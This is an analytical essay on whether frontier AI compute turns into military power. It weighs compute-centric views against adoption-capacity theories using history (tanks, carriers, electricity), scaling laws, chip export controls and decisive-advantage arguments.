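# Does Frontier AI Compute Translate into Military Power? The Evidence on How Armed Forces Adopt Technology

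## Frontier compute, military power and the idea of a binding constraint

Frontier compute means the large clusters of specialized chips on which companies train and run the most capable AI models. Armed forces now use AI to sort intelligence, plan operations, steer drones and break into computer networks, and governments treat the supply of these chips as a national security issue. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China, partly because American officials expect computing power to turn into military power. Scholars who study how armies adopt new technology tend to be less sure that it will. In many of the cases they study, new machines were available years before armed forces worked out how to fight with them.

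If armed forces mainly lack chips, then denying chips to a rival weakens it, and a lead in chips gives a military advantage. If they mostly lack usable data, trained people, secure networks or munitions, the same policy is expensive and achieves little. The evidence comes mainly from the United States, China and Ukraine, and interpreting it requires a few concepts.

### Training, inference and edge compute

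Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The largest known training run, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, used roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the industry. Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip that analysts use as a yardstick, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training, and might sustain 40 percent of that in a real run. At that rate, one H100 would need about 40,000 years to train Grok 4, and 100,000 of them would need a little under five months. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

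More training compute does not reliably produce a better model, though. On Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, Grok 4 scores about 147. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released half a year later, scores about 148 with an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly one eighty-sixth as many. Epoch AI labels its compute estimate for Grok 4 speculative, but an error of a few times would not close a gap that size. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some frontier models, took less than 10²⁶ operations. The very largest could still have used more, as one reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out.

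Inference compute is the capacity a developer or an army needs to run a finished model for its users. Unlike training compute, it is needed for as long as people use the model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. They drew 1.9 gigawatts, or about 1.1 kilowatts each. OpenAI split its compute in 2025 roughly evenly between research and inference, and the inference half served around a billion people. At that rate, a force of a million soldiers who used AI as lightly as the average ChatGPT customer would need fewer than 900 H100-equivalents, a tiny number. An intelligence agency running thousands of AI agents around the clock to read intercepts could need far more per head.

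Chip counts are also a poor guide to how many users or agents a force can serve, because inference speed depends heavily on memory and the links between chips as well as on raw arithmetic. Inference capacity for AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year while compute capacity grew only 2.6-fold, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*.

Edge compute is the small processor on a drone, vehicle or other device that works without a data center. Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a module small enough for a drone, draws between 7 and 25 watts and has 8 gigabytes of memory. An H100 draws up to 700 watts and has 80 gigabytes. Nvidia rates the H100 at about sixty times as many simple operations a second. Memory limits a drone more than speed does. A trillion-parameter model, about the size of the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, takes up around 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter,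 which would fill 13 H100s or 125 of the drone modules. So a drone carries a small model for a narrow task, such as keeping a camera locked on a truck, rather than a frontier model.

A drone could instead use a large model over a radio link, but in a war the enemy jams those links. The Cipher Brief, a national security outlet, reports that OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon gives access to its models only through the cloud, so nobody can build them into weapons, sensors or field equipment. In March 2026 the US Army announced ARIA, a project to make AI work where communications fail, but it was still at an early stage when The Cipher Brief described it.

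### Owning equipment and having military power

Military power here means the ability of armed forces to achieve their assigned objectives against an opponent. It can differ greatly from the equipment they own. In May 1940 France had more tanks facing Germany than Germany sent west, and many of the French tanks had thicker armor. But most French tanks lacked radios, and French doctrine scattered a large share of them among infantry formations. Germany concentrated its tanks in ten armored divisions that had radios and had practiced with aircraft. France fell in six weeks despite having more tanks, though historians still argue about how much luck and a bad French war plan contributed.

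A contract for an AI model and a hall full of chips are both equipment in this sense. Aaron Estes, a former defense and intelligence official who now works for a security company, told The Cipher Brief that the Pentagon's biggest obstacle is the gap between a prototype and a tool that people trust in operations. He said closing it takes clean data, secure places to run the software, clear rules about who may decide what, and connections to old systems that weren't designed for such tools. This is one practitioner's opinion, offered without measurements, but it identifies inputs other than compute that could be the bottleneck.

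### The binding constraint

A binding constraint is the input that would raise output now if there were more of it, while more of the other inputs would add little. For example, a hypothetical unit that finds and strikes targets needs five inputs in fixed proportion for each strike. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Input | Available per day | Needed per strike | Strikes it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
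| Inference compute | 500 chip-hours | 0.5 chip-hours | 1,000 |
| Aerial video | 480 hours | 2 hours | 240 |
| Slots on the targeting network | 150 | 1 | 150 |
| Attack drones | 90 | 1 | 90 |
| Trained analysts | 120 hours | 2 hours | 60 |

The unit can make 60 strikes a day, because output equals the smallest number in the last column. Doubling the compute raises the top row to 2,000, but the unit still makes 60 strikes. With 50% more analysts, it makes 90. At that point drones also become a binding constraint, and adding more analysts has no effect unless the unit also gets more drones.

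If an enemy cut the unit's chip supply in half, the unit would make just as many strikes, since the remaining chips would still allow 500. The enemy would have to take away more than 94 percent of the compute to reduce the number of strikes. The unit couldn't strike anything without chips, so compute is indispensable, yet a moderate blockade would not reduce its strikes. Whether chip restrictions weaken an army therefore depends on how close it is to the point where compute becomes the binding constraint.

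The example's weakness is that it assumes fixed proportions. Suppose a better model doubles the chip time per strike, halves the analyst time and changes nothing else. Compute now allows 500 strikes and analysts allow 120, so output rises from 60 to 90, the limit set by the drones. Compute was the most plentiful input, but using more of it per strike still raised output because it replaced scarce analyst time. Much of the disagreement about frontier compute is about how far a more capable AI can do the work of the analysts, engineers and trainers whom armed forces are short of.

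### Leads and lags

Time matters as well as quantity. The adoption lag is the time between a technology becoming available and a force using it effectively at scale. Suppose one side gets a new model at month 0 and takes 36 months to field it, while its rival gets an equally good model at month 6 and takes 24 months. The first side has the capability in the field at month 36 and the rival has it at month 30. In general:

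lead in fielded capability = lead in model release + (rival's adoption lag − own adoption lag)

With these numbers the lead is 6 + (24 − 36) = −6 months, so the side that was six months ahead in the laboratory is six months behind in the field. The 36 and the 24 are made up for illustration and are not evidence that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, adopts technology faster than the Pentagon does.

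The formula shows that long adoption lags erase a lead only if the leading side takes longer to adopt. If both sides take 36 months, a six-month lead in the laboratory is still a six-month lead in the field. The Cipher Brief makes a common mistake when it calls a lead of a few months "effectively meaningless from a military standpoint" because armed forces take years to absorb AI. A better argument is that lags of several years probably differ between countries by more than a few months, so the difference can easily exceed the lead. Estes himself says the three-month gap can vanish if the other side is quicker at turning AI into operations.

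The formula also assumes that a force starts from nothing with every new model. That assumption fits tanks better than software. Once a force has a secure network, working data feeds, approval rules and trained users, it might swap in a newer model within weeks. If both sides in the example cut their lags to one month, the lead would return to the full six months. So slow adoption could cancel a lead in models for years and then stop doing so fairly suddenly.

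### How large the model lead is

One way to estimate the length of the lead in models is to compare the best closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service, with the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run on suitable hardware. Any army with that hardware can have models at least as good as the best open-weight ones.

The most recent estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones is in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). He takes an open-weight model's score on a common index and finds the first day a publicly available closed model reached it. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, and the leading model overall, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's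 Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months from the length of tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a gap of six to seven months in hacking skills. *How far behind are open models?* analysed 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can't tune a model to questions they have never seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide to military work, most of which appears in no public benchmark.

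With any of these figures, the rival in the example above is still ahead in the field, since the model lead would have to exceed twelve months to outweigh the assumed difference in lags. But the gap between closed and open models is only a rough proxy for the gap between the United States and China. Ergo is American, some Chinese companies keep their models closed, and developers in both countries have stronger models that they haven't released. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that the real difference could be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest.

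### Two answers and what would count for each

One view is that frontier compute determines military power. Models improve fairly predictably as developers train them with more compute, a pattern known as scaling laws, and the side with more chips can also run more copies to do analysis around the clock and search for flaws in enemy software. About 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the AI computing capacity of Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7 percent of that of the largest in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The strongest argument for this view is that a sufficiently capable model could do much of the work that slows adoption, such as writing integration code, cleaning data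 and training staff, so the side with the best model would also adopt it fastest. On this view slow adoption is temporary, and a rival short of chips will be at a serious disadvantage once it ends.

The other answer is that adoption is the binding constraint, because armed forces can already get more AI than they know how to use. A model a few months behind the best is free to download, while data, testing, production and training are scarce, as is what the political scientist Michael Horowitz calls adoption capacity, a state's money and organizational ability to take up a new way of fighting. Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a paper for the London institute Chatham House, divides the AI race into races to reach the frontier, to spread AI through the economy and to find uses for it. She thinks China and smaller countries are better placed in the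 last two. Her paper deliberately leaves aside whether AI works on the battlefield, so it offers useful terms for this answer but little evidence. If this answer is right, denying chips to a rival mostly removes computing power that the rival could spare.

The case for the compute answer would be stronger if forces that had the data, people and weapons they needed still had to ration AI because they lacked chips. It would also be stronger if the newest model could do military tasks that a six-month-old one can't, and especially if adoption lags shrank as models improved. Evidence for the adoption answer would include two units getting very different results from the same model, small models on cheap processors having large effects in combat, and delays that program managers blame on security approval or missing data while chips sit idle.

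Much of the news, such as signed contracts, benchmark scores and large drone orders, counts for neither because it describes only equipment. The answer may also differ by mission, since an agent that searches software for flaws needs little besides compute and a network connection, while a drone over a trench needs a pilot, a battery and an explosive charge.

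## What military innovation research predicts

Research on military innovation mostly supports the second answer, that adoption is the limiting factor. But its main theories disagree about which countries adoption favors, and scholars developed them before armed forces had modern language models.

The theories distinguish a new machine from a new way of fighting. Horowitz recounts in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) that every country in Europe had access to railroads, rifles and the telegraph by the middle of the 19th century. Prussia was the first to work out how to use them together to move an army quickly, and the others then reorganized to catch up. Horowitz reserves the term "military innovation" for such changes in how armies fight, and in 2018 he thought no use of AI qualified yet.

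### Adoption-capacity theory

Horowitz set out his general theory in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). The theory begins with one force showing the world what an innovation can do, as the United States did with the atomic bomb at Hiroshima. Other states can then copy the innovation, try to counter it, ally with a state that has it, or stay neutral. Horowitz argues that two requirements for adopting an innovation shape this choice and determine whether a state that tries to copy it succeeds.

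Financial intensity is the money and materials a force must mobilize to adopt the innovation. It depends mostly on the price of each unit, and it is lower if civilians buy the same technology. Organizational capital is a force's ability to change its doctrine, education and training. According to a student critique of the book, the Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review*, Horowitz estimates it from how broadly a force defines its job, how much it spends on experiments, and how old it is. He counts age from the state's last regime change or last defeat in a major war. The theory is that older organizations have accumulated more people with the power to block change.

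To estimate how much organizational capital an innovation demands, Horowitz looks at the force that first mastered it. A state adopts successfully if two conditions hold:

its money ≥ the money required, and its organizational capital ≥ the organizational capital required.

Extra money therefore does nothing for a force whose organization falls short, just as extra chips did nothing for the hypothetical targeting unit that was short of analysts. An expensive innovation spreads slowly and favors the states that are already strongest. One that requires major reorganization also spreads slowly, but large, successful forces have the most trouble adopting it, and whoever adapts first stays ahead for longer.

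| Money needed | Organizational change needed | Horowitz's case | Expected spread | Who tends to gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Aircraft carriers | Very slow | The first rich force to reorganize, for a long time |
| High | Low | Nuclear weapons | Slow | Rich states |
| Low | High | Suicide bombing | Uneven | Young, flexible organizations |
| Low | Low | None | Fast | Nearly everyone, so leads are short |

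Britain invented the aircraft carrier in 1918. But the Royal Navy was the best in the world at fighting with battleships, and its admirals wanted carriers mainly so that planes could spot for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies, with less invested in battleships, used carriers as floating airfields that could strike on their own. After 1945 most navies didn't try to adopt carrier warfare. They preferred to counter carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles, according to a review of *The Diffusion of Military Power* in Strategic Studies Quarterly. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed, and China's navy worked on it for two decades before it began to get good at it.

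Nuclear weapons are very expensive, but a state with one crude bomb gains enormous power without retraining its army. The theory predicts that rich states will get them first and that poorer ones will follow as knowledge spreads and trained scientists become more common. It is less good at explaining which states will try to build them. The Yale reviewer points out that North Korea built a bomb with one of the world's poorest economies, while South Korea gave up its program once the United States had promised to protect it. Horowitz accepts that threats and alliances affect what states want, but his theory is mainly about what they are able to do.

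He rates the dreadnought, the big-gun battleship that Britain launched in 1906, in the middle on both costs. It was so much better than earlier battleships that Britain's large existing fleet lost much of its value, which helped Germany narrow the gap. Something similar could happen with AI if a new generation of models made a leading army's older systems useless.

No single row of the table fits AI. Training a frontier model is very expensive. Downloading an open-weight model is nearly free, but a force that wants to use it for more than paperwork may have to change who analyzes, plans and decides. That puts much of military AI in the same row as suicide bombing, so the evidence for that row is important.

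### The suicide-bombing test

In *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010), Horowitz statistically tested the adoption of suicide bombing, which the Lebanese group Hezbollah made famous in the early 1980s. The parts for a suicide bomb cost about $150, so almost any terrorist group can afford one. The organizational demands are much greater. A group must find people willing to kill themselves, train them differently and accept losing members and their knowledge. From a database of 823 groups, Horowitz kept the 233 that had carried out more than one attack and killed at least one person, then tested whether a group's age predicted its adoption of the tactic.

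Age strongly predicted adoption among religious groups. The estimated probability of adoption was 50 to 60 percent for groups up to five years old, 27 percent at fifteen years and 15 percent at twenty-two. For nonreligious groups, the probability never passed 7.5 percent in the first five years, and age made no significant difference. Horowitz also stresses personal contact. Al Qaeda had money, weapons and committed members, but it sent people to learn from Hezbollah before bombing two American embassies in East Africa in 1998. If the same holds for AI, an army that trains with an experienced user will learn more than one that only downloads the model.

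The political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli reanalyzed the case in *The spread of military innovations* (2014) and defended their criticism in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz* (2015). Horowitz counted a group's age from its founding to 2006, even if the group had disbanded long before. A group that formed in 1983 and lasted one year has an age of 23, while one that formed in 2005 has an age of 1. The variable measures how recently a group formed rather than how set in its ways it had become. Of the 41 groups that adopted suicide bombing, 18 formed after the attacks of September 11, 2001. They may have adopted it because they were unusually flexible, or because they formed when the tactic was famous and in wars where it was common.

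Gilli and Gilli also object that Horowitz assumed every group wanted to use suicide attacks, and so treated any group that didn't as unable to. They added a measure of motive, the number of armored vehicles per hundred soldiers in the army a group was fighting, because ordinary attacks work badly against a well-protected enemy. With that measure included, the organizational variable was no longer significant at the 5 percent level in seven of their nine models. Horowitz replied that most suicide attacks hit fixed targets such as police stations, for which a count of armored vehicles is not very informative, and that the vehicle data end in 2001. Gilli and Gilli concede that the measure is an imperfect proxy.

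I think the fair reading is that the suicide-bombing data don't support the theory, and don't refute it either.

The evidence from navies and nuclear weapons is unaffected, and Gilli and Gilli say that organizational factors do generally matter. Their other work found that organizational problems slowed the spread of drone warfare. Still, the theory can no longer rely on its only case in which the hardware was almost free, which is the case most like an open-weight model. The point about motive also applies to AI, since a peacetime headquarters that ignores an AI tool may have no pressing reason to use it, however capable it is.

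### First movers and followers

In his 2018 article, Horowitz compared AI to electricity and the combustion engine, which are useful in many machines but are not weapons themselves. In one of his two scenarios for how AI could spread, its military uses stay close to its commercial ones, so companies around the world copy each other's advances and armies get them soon afterward. First-mover advantages would then be short-lived, and a force would stand out by how well it designs its units, training and plans around tools that its rivals also have.

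Leads would last longer if the most important uses, such as software that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed, had no civilian counterpart, or if only the richest countries and companies could afford the computing power needed for training. The second part of his argument supports the view that compute translates into military power, but he added that a finished algorithm needs far less hardware to run than to train, so it can spread like other software.

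General-purpose models have so far spread quickly, as the short lead of closed models over open-weight ones shows. There is no open market for the software that connects a model to radars, weapons and classified networks. Both of Horowitz's scenarios could therefore hold at once, with models spreading in months while the systems around them take years. A country's lead would then come mostly from those systems.

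Horowitz also expected some uses to meet more resistance than others. Project Maven, a Pentagon program that uses AI to sort drone video, threatened nobody's career, so he thought it would be fairly easy to adopt. He expected swarms of cheap drones that replace crewed aircraft to be harder to adopt, because fighter pilots dominate the US Air Force. The US Navy had already tested the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on a carrier by itself, but then funded the MQ-25, a drone that refuels crewed jets, instead of an armed successor.

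Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger now at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, also sees military AI as a competition in adoption. In his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, he writes that countries compete over data, computing power, talent and institutions. He argues that institutions turn the other three into useful capabilities, so a country with plenty of chips can still fall behind.

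### Electricity as a precedent

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, and Allan Dafoe, of the AI company DeepMind, doubt that a commercial technology makes countries more equal in military power. *Engines of power* (2023) examines what economists call general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, have uses almost everywhere and require changes in many other technologies. When armed forces adopt such a technology, it causes what Ding and Dafoe call a general-purpose military transformation. Its effects are spread over many uses and take decades, and some come indirectly through more productive factories.

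Electricity is the main case. Armies and navies used it for searchlights, telephones, radio and electrically fired guns, rather than the electric rays of destruction that writers in the 1890s had expected. On dreadnoughts, electrical communications and range finders let officers direct all the heavy guns from one place, which made long-range fire practical. Electric motors also helped factories mass-produce weapons. The United States built more than 250,000 planes in the Second World War, more than Britain and Germany combined.

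Military organizations slowed the adoption of new technology. The US Navy could have begun using radio in 1899 but took 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard their own ships. The US Army paid an electrician-sergeant about $40 a month when a civilian with similar skills earned about $100.

Russia had early successes with military uses of electricity, but they didn't lead to wider adoption. In 1877 Japan sent a delegation to study Russia's electric mines. In 1904, during its war with Japan, Russia jammed the radios of Japanese battleships, the first use of electronic warfare in combat. But Russia had few skilled electricians and no leading electrical companies. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two main armies had only 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. The Germans read its marching orders, won the battle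 and took 100,000 prisoners. Historians also blame bad supply and quarrelling commanders, so the shortage of communications equipment can't explain the whole defeat.

To test whether Russia was simply poor and badly run, Ding and Dafoe look at its submarines, which were new at the same time but had few civilian uses. Russia did much better with them. It launched the world's first minelaying submarine in 1912, and its Bars-class boats sank eight merchant ships in the Baltic in 1916 and 1917, while British submarines sank 15 there during the war. Poverty and bad management should have held back submarines too, so the weak electrical industry looks like a real cause. The comparison is imperfect because Russian submarines also suffered from dependence on German diesel-electric engines.

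For AI, this predicts that armed forces will benefit more from a large pool of ordinary AI engineers and a strong civilian industry than from a few star researchers. If the strongest armies also have the best links to industry, AI will reinforce the existing balance of power. Horowitz's theory instead treats the leading power as the one most at risk of missing a disruptive change. For the United States, the outcome depends on how firm its links to AI companies are. Google worked on Project Maven, for example, but decided in 2018 not to renew the contract after its employees protested.

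Ding makes the same argument about whole economies in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, that spreading a technology widely matters more than inventing it. Japan led in semiconductors, computer hardware and consumer electronics in the 1980s, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* recounts, but the United States used computers across more of its workforce and had more software engineers. For similar reasons, Ding thinks the United States is better placed than China to build the skills AI requires, according to a 2025 review roundtable in Asia Policy. He calls such forecasts speculative. His evidence also concerns economic growth over decades, whereas a war might be over in months.

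Part of the electricity case supports the compute answer. Russia imported its high-voltage transformers and measuring instruments, and when war cut off those imports, its industry couldn't make replacements. Chip export controls target a similar dependence. But Russia was also short of trained people, so we can't tell from this case how much the lost imports mattered on their own.

Ding and Dafoe's estimate of the delay is shakier than their account of Russia. They suggest that if AI follows electricity's timeline, its full military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. But the length of the lag depends on the starting point. Radio took 26 years if we count from Heinrich Hertz's laboratory demonstration of radio waves in 1888 to the British navy's patchy global network in 1914, but only 14 if we count from the first British fleet radios in 1900. Submarines took about 13 years to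 go from the first modern boat in 1900 to substantial fleets in all the leading navies, so by the second count radio was hardly slower. Counting 14 years from Project Maven in 2017 gives 2031 for AI. Neither date is a reliable forecast, and the gap between them shows how little we can infer about timing from the precedent.

### Cheap prediction, scarce judgment

In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay (2020) start from economics instead of history. They describe machine learning as cheap prediction, where prediction means filling in missing information from the available data. Identifying a vehicle in a blurry photograph and translating an intercepted message are both predictions in this sense. A decision also requires data, a judgment about what the possible outcomes are worth, and an action. They argue that cheaper prediction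 makes good data and sound judgment more valuable, just as cheaper bread leads people to buy more butter.

Suppose a model estimates the probability p that a truck is a missile launcher. Destroying a launcher is worth 1, and hitting a civilian truck costs c. A strike has positive expected value if

p × 1 > (1 − p) × c, which means p > c / (1 + c).

With c = 9 the threshold is 90 percent, and with c = 99 it is 99 percent. If the model's estimate of p is 95 percent, the commander should strike in the first case and hold fire in the second. A better model estimates p more accurately, but c depends on what a government is willing to do to win.

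If a commander can fix c in advance for a whole class of targets, such as missiles flying toward a ship, a machine can apply it thousands of times a day. If c varies with the street, the hour and the state of peace talks, someone has to judge it again for each prediction. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect automation to go furthest in logistics and administration, where data are plentiful and goals are clear. They expect people and machines to work together in intelligence and planning, where data are plentiful but judgments are hard. Automation is dangerous where goals are clear but data are poor, because an autonomous weapon might misidentify civilians with high confidence and fire on them. They expect people to keep the advantage in strategy and command, where data are poor and judgments are hard.

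Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, expect wars fought with AI to involve a lot of uncertainty and friction. An intelligent enemy will poison a model's data, or change its own behavior so that the model's predictions are out of date. Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that armed forces that use AI will need better-educated people, including junior soldiers who can tell when a model's data are unreliable.

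The argument has two weak spots. First, language models can follow written instructions. A model can apply the rules of engagement to a description of the scene, so a commander can specify more judgment in advance than seemed possible in 2020, although somebody still has to decide what the rules are. Second, a force with good data and good judgment might want vastly more predictions as they become easier to produce, and inference compute could then become its binding constraint.

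### How far to trust the theories

Horowitz's book rests on four cases, each with a different combination of financial and organizational demands. With only one case per combination, nobody can tell which features of carrier warfare come from its high demands and which are peculiar to carriers. Ding and Dafoe have one main case and one comparison, and they acknowledge the limits of that. More cases are available to study, since a review they cite found sixty military innovations in 73 books and articles.

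This reasoning also risks being circular, because adoption capacity explains nothing if the only evidence that a force could adopt an innovation is that it did. Horowitz tried to avoid this by measuring capacity beforehand, but his measures leave a lot of room for interpretation. He counts a force's age from its country's last change of regime or defeat in a major war. By that rule, the People's Liberation Army is 77 years old, counting from 1949. The American armed forces are about 250 years old if the United States has never lost a major war, 51 if Vietnam counts as a loss, and 5 if Afghanistan does. Depending on the choice, they rate as either far more rigid or far more flexible than the PLA. The definition of success is also debatable. The Yale reviewer complains that Horowitz sets the standard for carrier adoption so high that France, which operates a nuclear-powered carrier, may count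 as a failure.

The hardest problem in applying these theories to AI is that AI might do some of the organizational work itself, which is the main argument that compute translates into military power. An electric motor couldn't train electricians or rewrite a manual. Horowitz limited his 2018 article to narrow systems, such as programs that play Go, and Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote that recent progress had not come from automating the human mind.

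Whether AI's help with that work would shorten adoption much is still disputed, but historical cases suggest where it could. Russia lacked electricians, and a technology that supplied their skills might have helped it a great deal. The US Navy had the radios, but captains who didn't want orders from shore slowed their adoption. Better AI should therefore shorten delays caused by missing skills sooner than those caused by rank, budgets and legal authority.

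## The case that compute decides, and whether stronger AI would speed adoption

The strongest case that computing power decides military power rests on three claims. More compute makes AI models more capable in general, general capability carries over to military work, and a government can keep a rival short of chips. If all three are true, a lead in chips becomes a military advantage. Whether stronger AI would also do much of the work needed for armed forces to adopt it is a separate question.

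### From chips to capability

Ben Buchanan, a scholar at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) who later worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, set out the framework behind this argument in 2020. His CSET paper *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy* divides machine learning into data, algorithms and computing power. In *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, also from CSET, he complained that policymakers focused on data and algorithms, where China does well, and treated compute as a dull commodity.

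Compute is also the easiest of the three to control. Anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset, but chips are physical objects that only a few factories can make. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare chips to uranium, which let the states that secured it limit who else got nuclear weapons. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads AI at Meta.

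The link between compute and capability rests on scaling laws. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next piece of a text it has never seen. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that if developers choose the size of the model and the amount of data well, loss falls as a power of training compute, C:

loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the loss by about 0.89, a cut of 11 percent. The pattern held over many orders of magnitude, so companies could plan around it, and models got better at coding and answering questions as their loss fell. But the law predicts loss rather than any particular skill, so a general can't use it to predict when a model will be able to plan an air campaign.

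Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used to train record-breaking models doubled every 3.4 months, growing more than elevenfold a year. CSET judged that trend unsustainable, and growth did slow, but only to fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020, according to Epoch AI.

Algorithms improve quickly too, which makes a lead in chips worth less time than one might expect. Captain Kyle Dotterrer of the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, writing for the Modern War Institute, puts the gain in algorithmic efficiency at about threefold a year. If compute grows fivefold and each operation does three times as much, effective compute grows about fifteenfold a year. The United States has roughly seven times as much AI compute as China. Suppose that the same ratio holds for the largest training runs, that both countries keep growing at this rate and that algorithms spread freely. China's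 lag is then

ln 7 / ln 15 ≈ 0.72 years,

or about nine months. That is near the top of the measured gaps between closed and open-weight models, which run from three to ten months.

By the same calculation, compute would matter much more if export controls froze the size of China's training runs. China's effective compute would then grow only threefold a year, and it would need 21 months to match today's best American model. By then the American frontier would be much further ahead. The compute argument therefore depends less on the size of the present lead than on whether controls can stop China's training runs from growing.

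The claim that general capability carries over to military work is most convincing for jobs that involve working with text, code and plans. Szewczyk (2025), in *The Military Needs Frontier Models*, argues that larger models handle complexity and keep track of context better than small ones, and warns against relying on "good enough" AI for critical missions. Grossman and Goldman (2026), in *From Data to Victory*, argue that armed forces should compete to analyze their data better rather than race to deploy the most powerful models. Both could be right for different jobs. Comparing three plans requires a capable model, but a model asked to locate the enemy's fuel depots needs recent photographs.

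Dotterrer disputes the claim that governments can control chips. The physics of nuclear fission has been in textbooks for decades, yet only nine countries have built a bomb, because governments can intercept enriched uranium. AI chips, by contrast, are commercial goods with a growing supply. In December 2025 the White House let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, and 18 of the world's 20 largest clusters at the time mainly used chips of that generation. China also has more than twice America's electricity generating capacity.

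The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) still wants to keep frontier training in the United States and its closest allies, and to deny China any compute that would give it a meaningful military advantage. Buchanan, one of the best-known advocates of the compute argument, later took a more modest view. In *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a ChinaTalk interview from late 2025, he says that leadership in compute gives the United States time, but that the advantage disappears without more energy, better enforcement and excellent adoption inside the government.

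### The argument for decisive advantage

None of this rules out AI becoming so much stronger that a lead of a few months is decisive. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines a decisive strategic advantage as a state's ability to get the outcomes it wants across all forms of power and to keep that position indefinitely.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the best-known case in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 book-length essay *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence, AI far smarter than any person, to supply billions of automated scientists and engineers that would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. Lawfare pointed out that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on this forecast. That gives him a financial interest in the forecast but doesn't make it wrong.

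Aschenbrenner's main analogy is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition had better sensors, guided weapons and early stealth aircraft. The coalition lost 292 troops and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this difference to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. If AI makes military technology advance ten times as fast, a lead of two or three years would give the same advantage.

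The same arithmetic makes today's lead look small. Three months at ten times the normal speed is two and a half years of ordinary progress, and nine months is seven and a half. Aschenbrenner answers that AI may improve itself so fast that a few months separate roughly human-level systems from vastly superhuman ones. *Demonstrating Restraint* describes the same mechanism, on which the argument depends, as a small lead that compounds into a large one.

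The Gulf War is also an odd example of invention mattering more than adoption. The coalition had already built its weapons in large numbers and trained with them for years. A state that had only invented them in January 1991 would have had designs but no weapons to fight with. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that the technology was so deadly because the coalition could use it to exploit Iraqi mistakes, such as badly prepared positions and a lack of forward sentries.

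Hendrycks and colleagues divide the possible advantage into two levels. Subnuclear dominance would let a state subdue its rivals without upsetting nuclear deterrence, for example with better drones or a cyberweapon that wrecks a country's infrastructure. A strategic monopoly would end nuclear deterrence. AI might create one by finding submarines, locating every mobile missile launcher, or running a missile defense that stops the missiles that survive a first strike.

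A country seeking a strategic monopoly must be able to stop a rival's nuclear warheads with extraordinary reliability. Suppose the rival has 200 warheads and the attacker can stop each one with a probability of 99 percent, independently of the others. The chance of stopping all of them is 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13 percent. At 99.9 percent it is 82 percent, which still leaves nearly a one-in-five chance that at least one gets through. Real failures wouldn't be independent, because a single wrong assumption could let dozens of warheads through at once. Stronger AI would help design an attack on the arsenal, but no attacker can rehearse against the real one, so a leader would have to trust the plan without a full test.

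In response to the decisive-advantage argument, *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says a small lead may not be enough, since military strength also depends on how many weapons a state has. But slow production can hurt the defender too. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the US Navy's Columbia-class missile submarine. Construction of the first boat began in 2020, the Navy expects to receive it in 2031, and the class will serve until late in the century. If AI made it possible to track such submarines in the 2030s, the United States couldn't quickly build different ones. This is the best reason to take the decisive-advantage argument seriously even if adoption stays slow, because an attacker might need only a new way to process data from sensors it already has.

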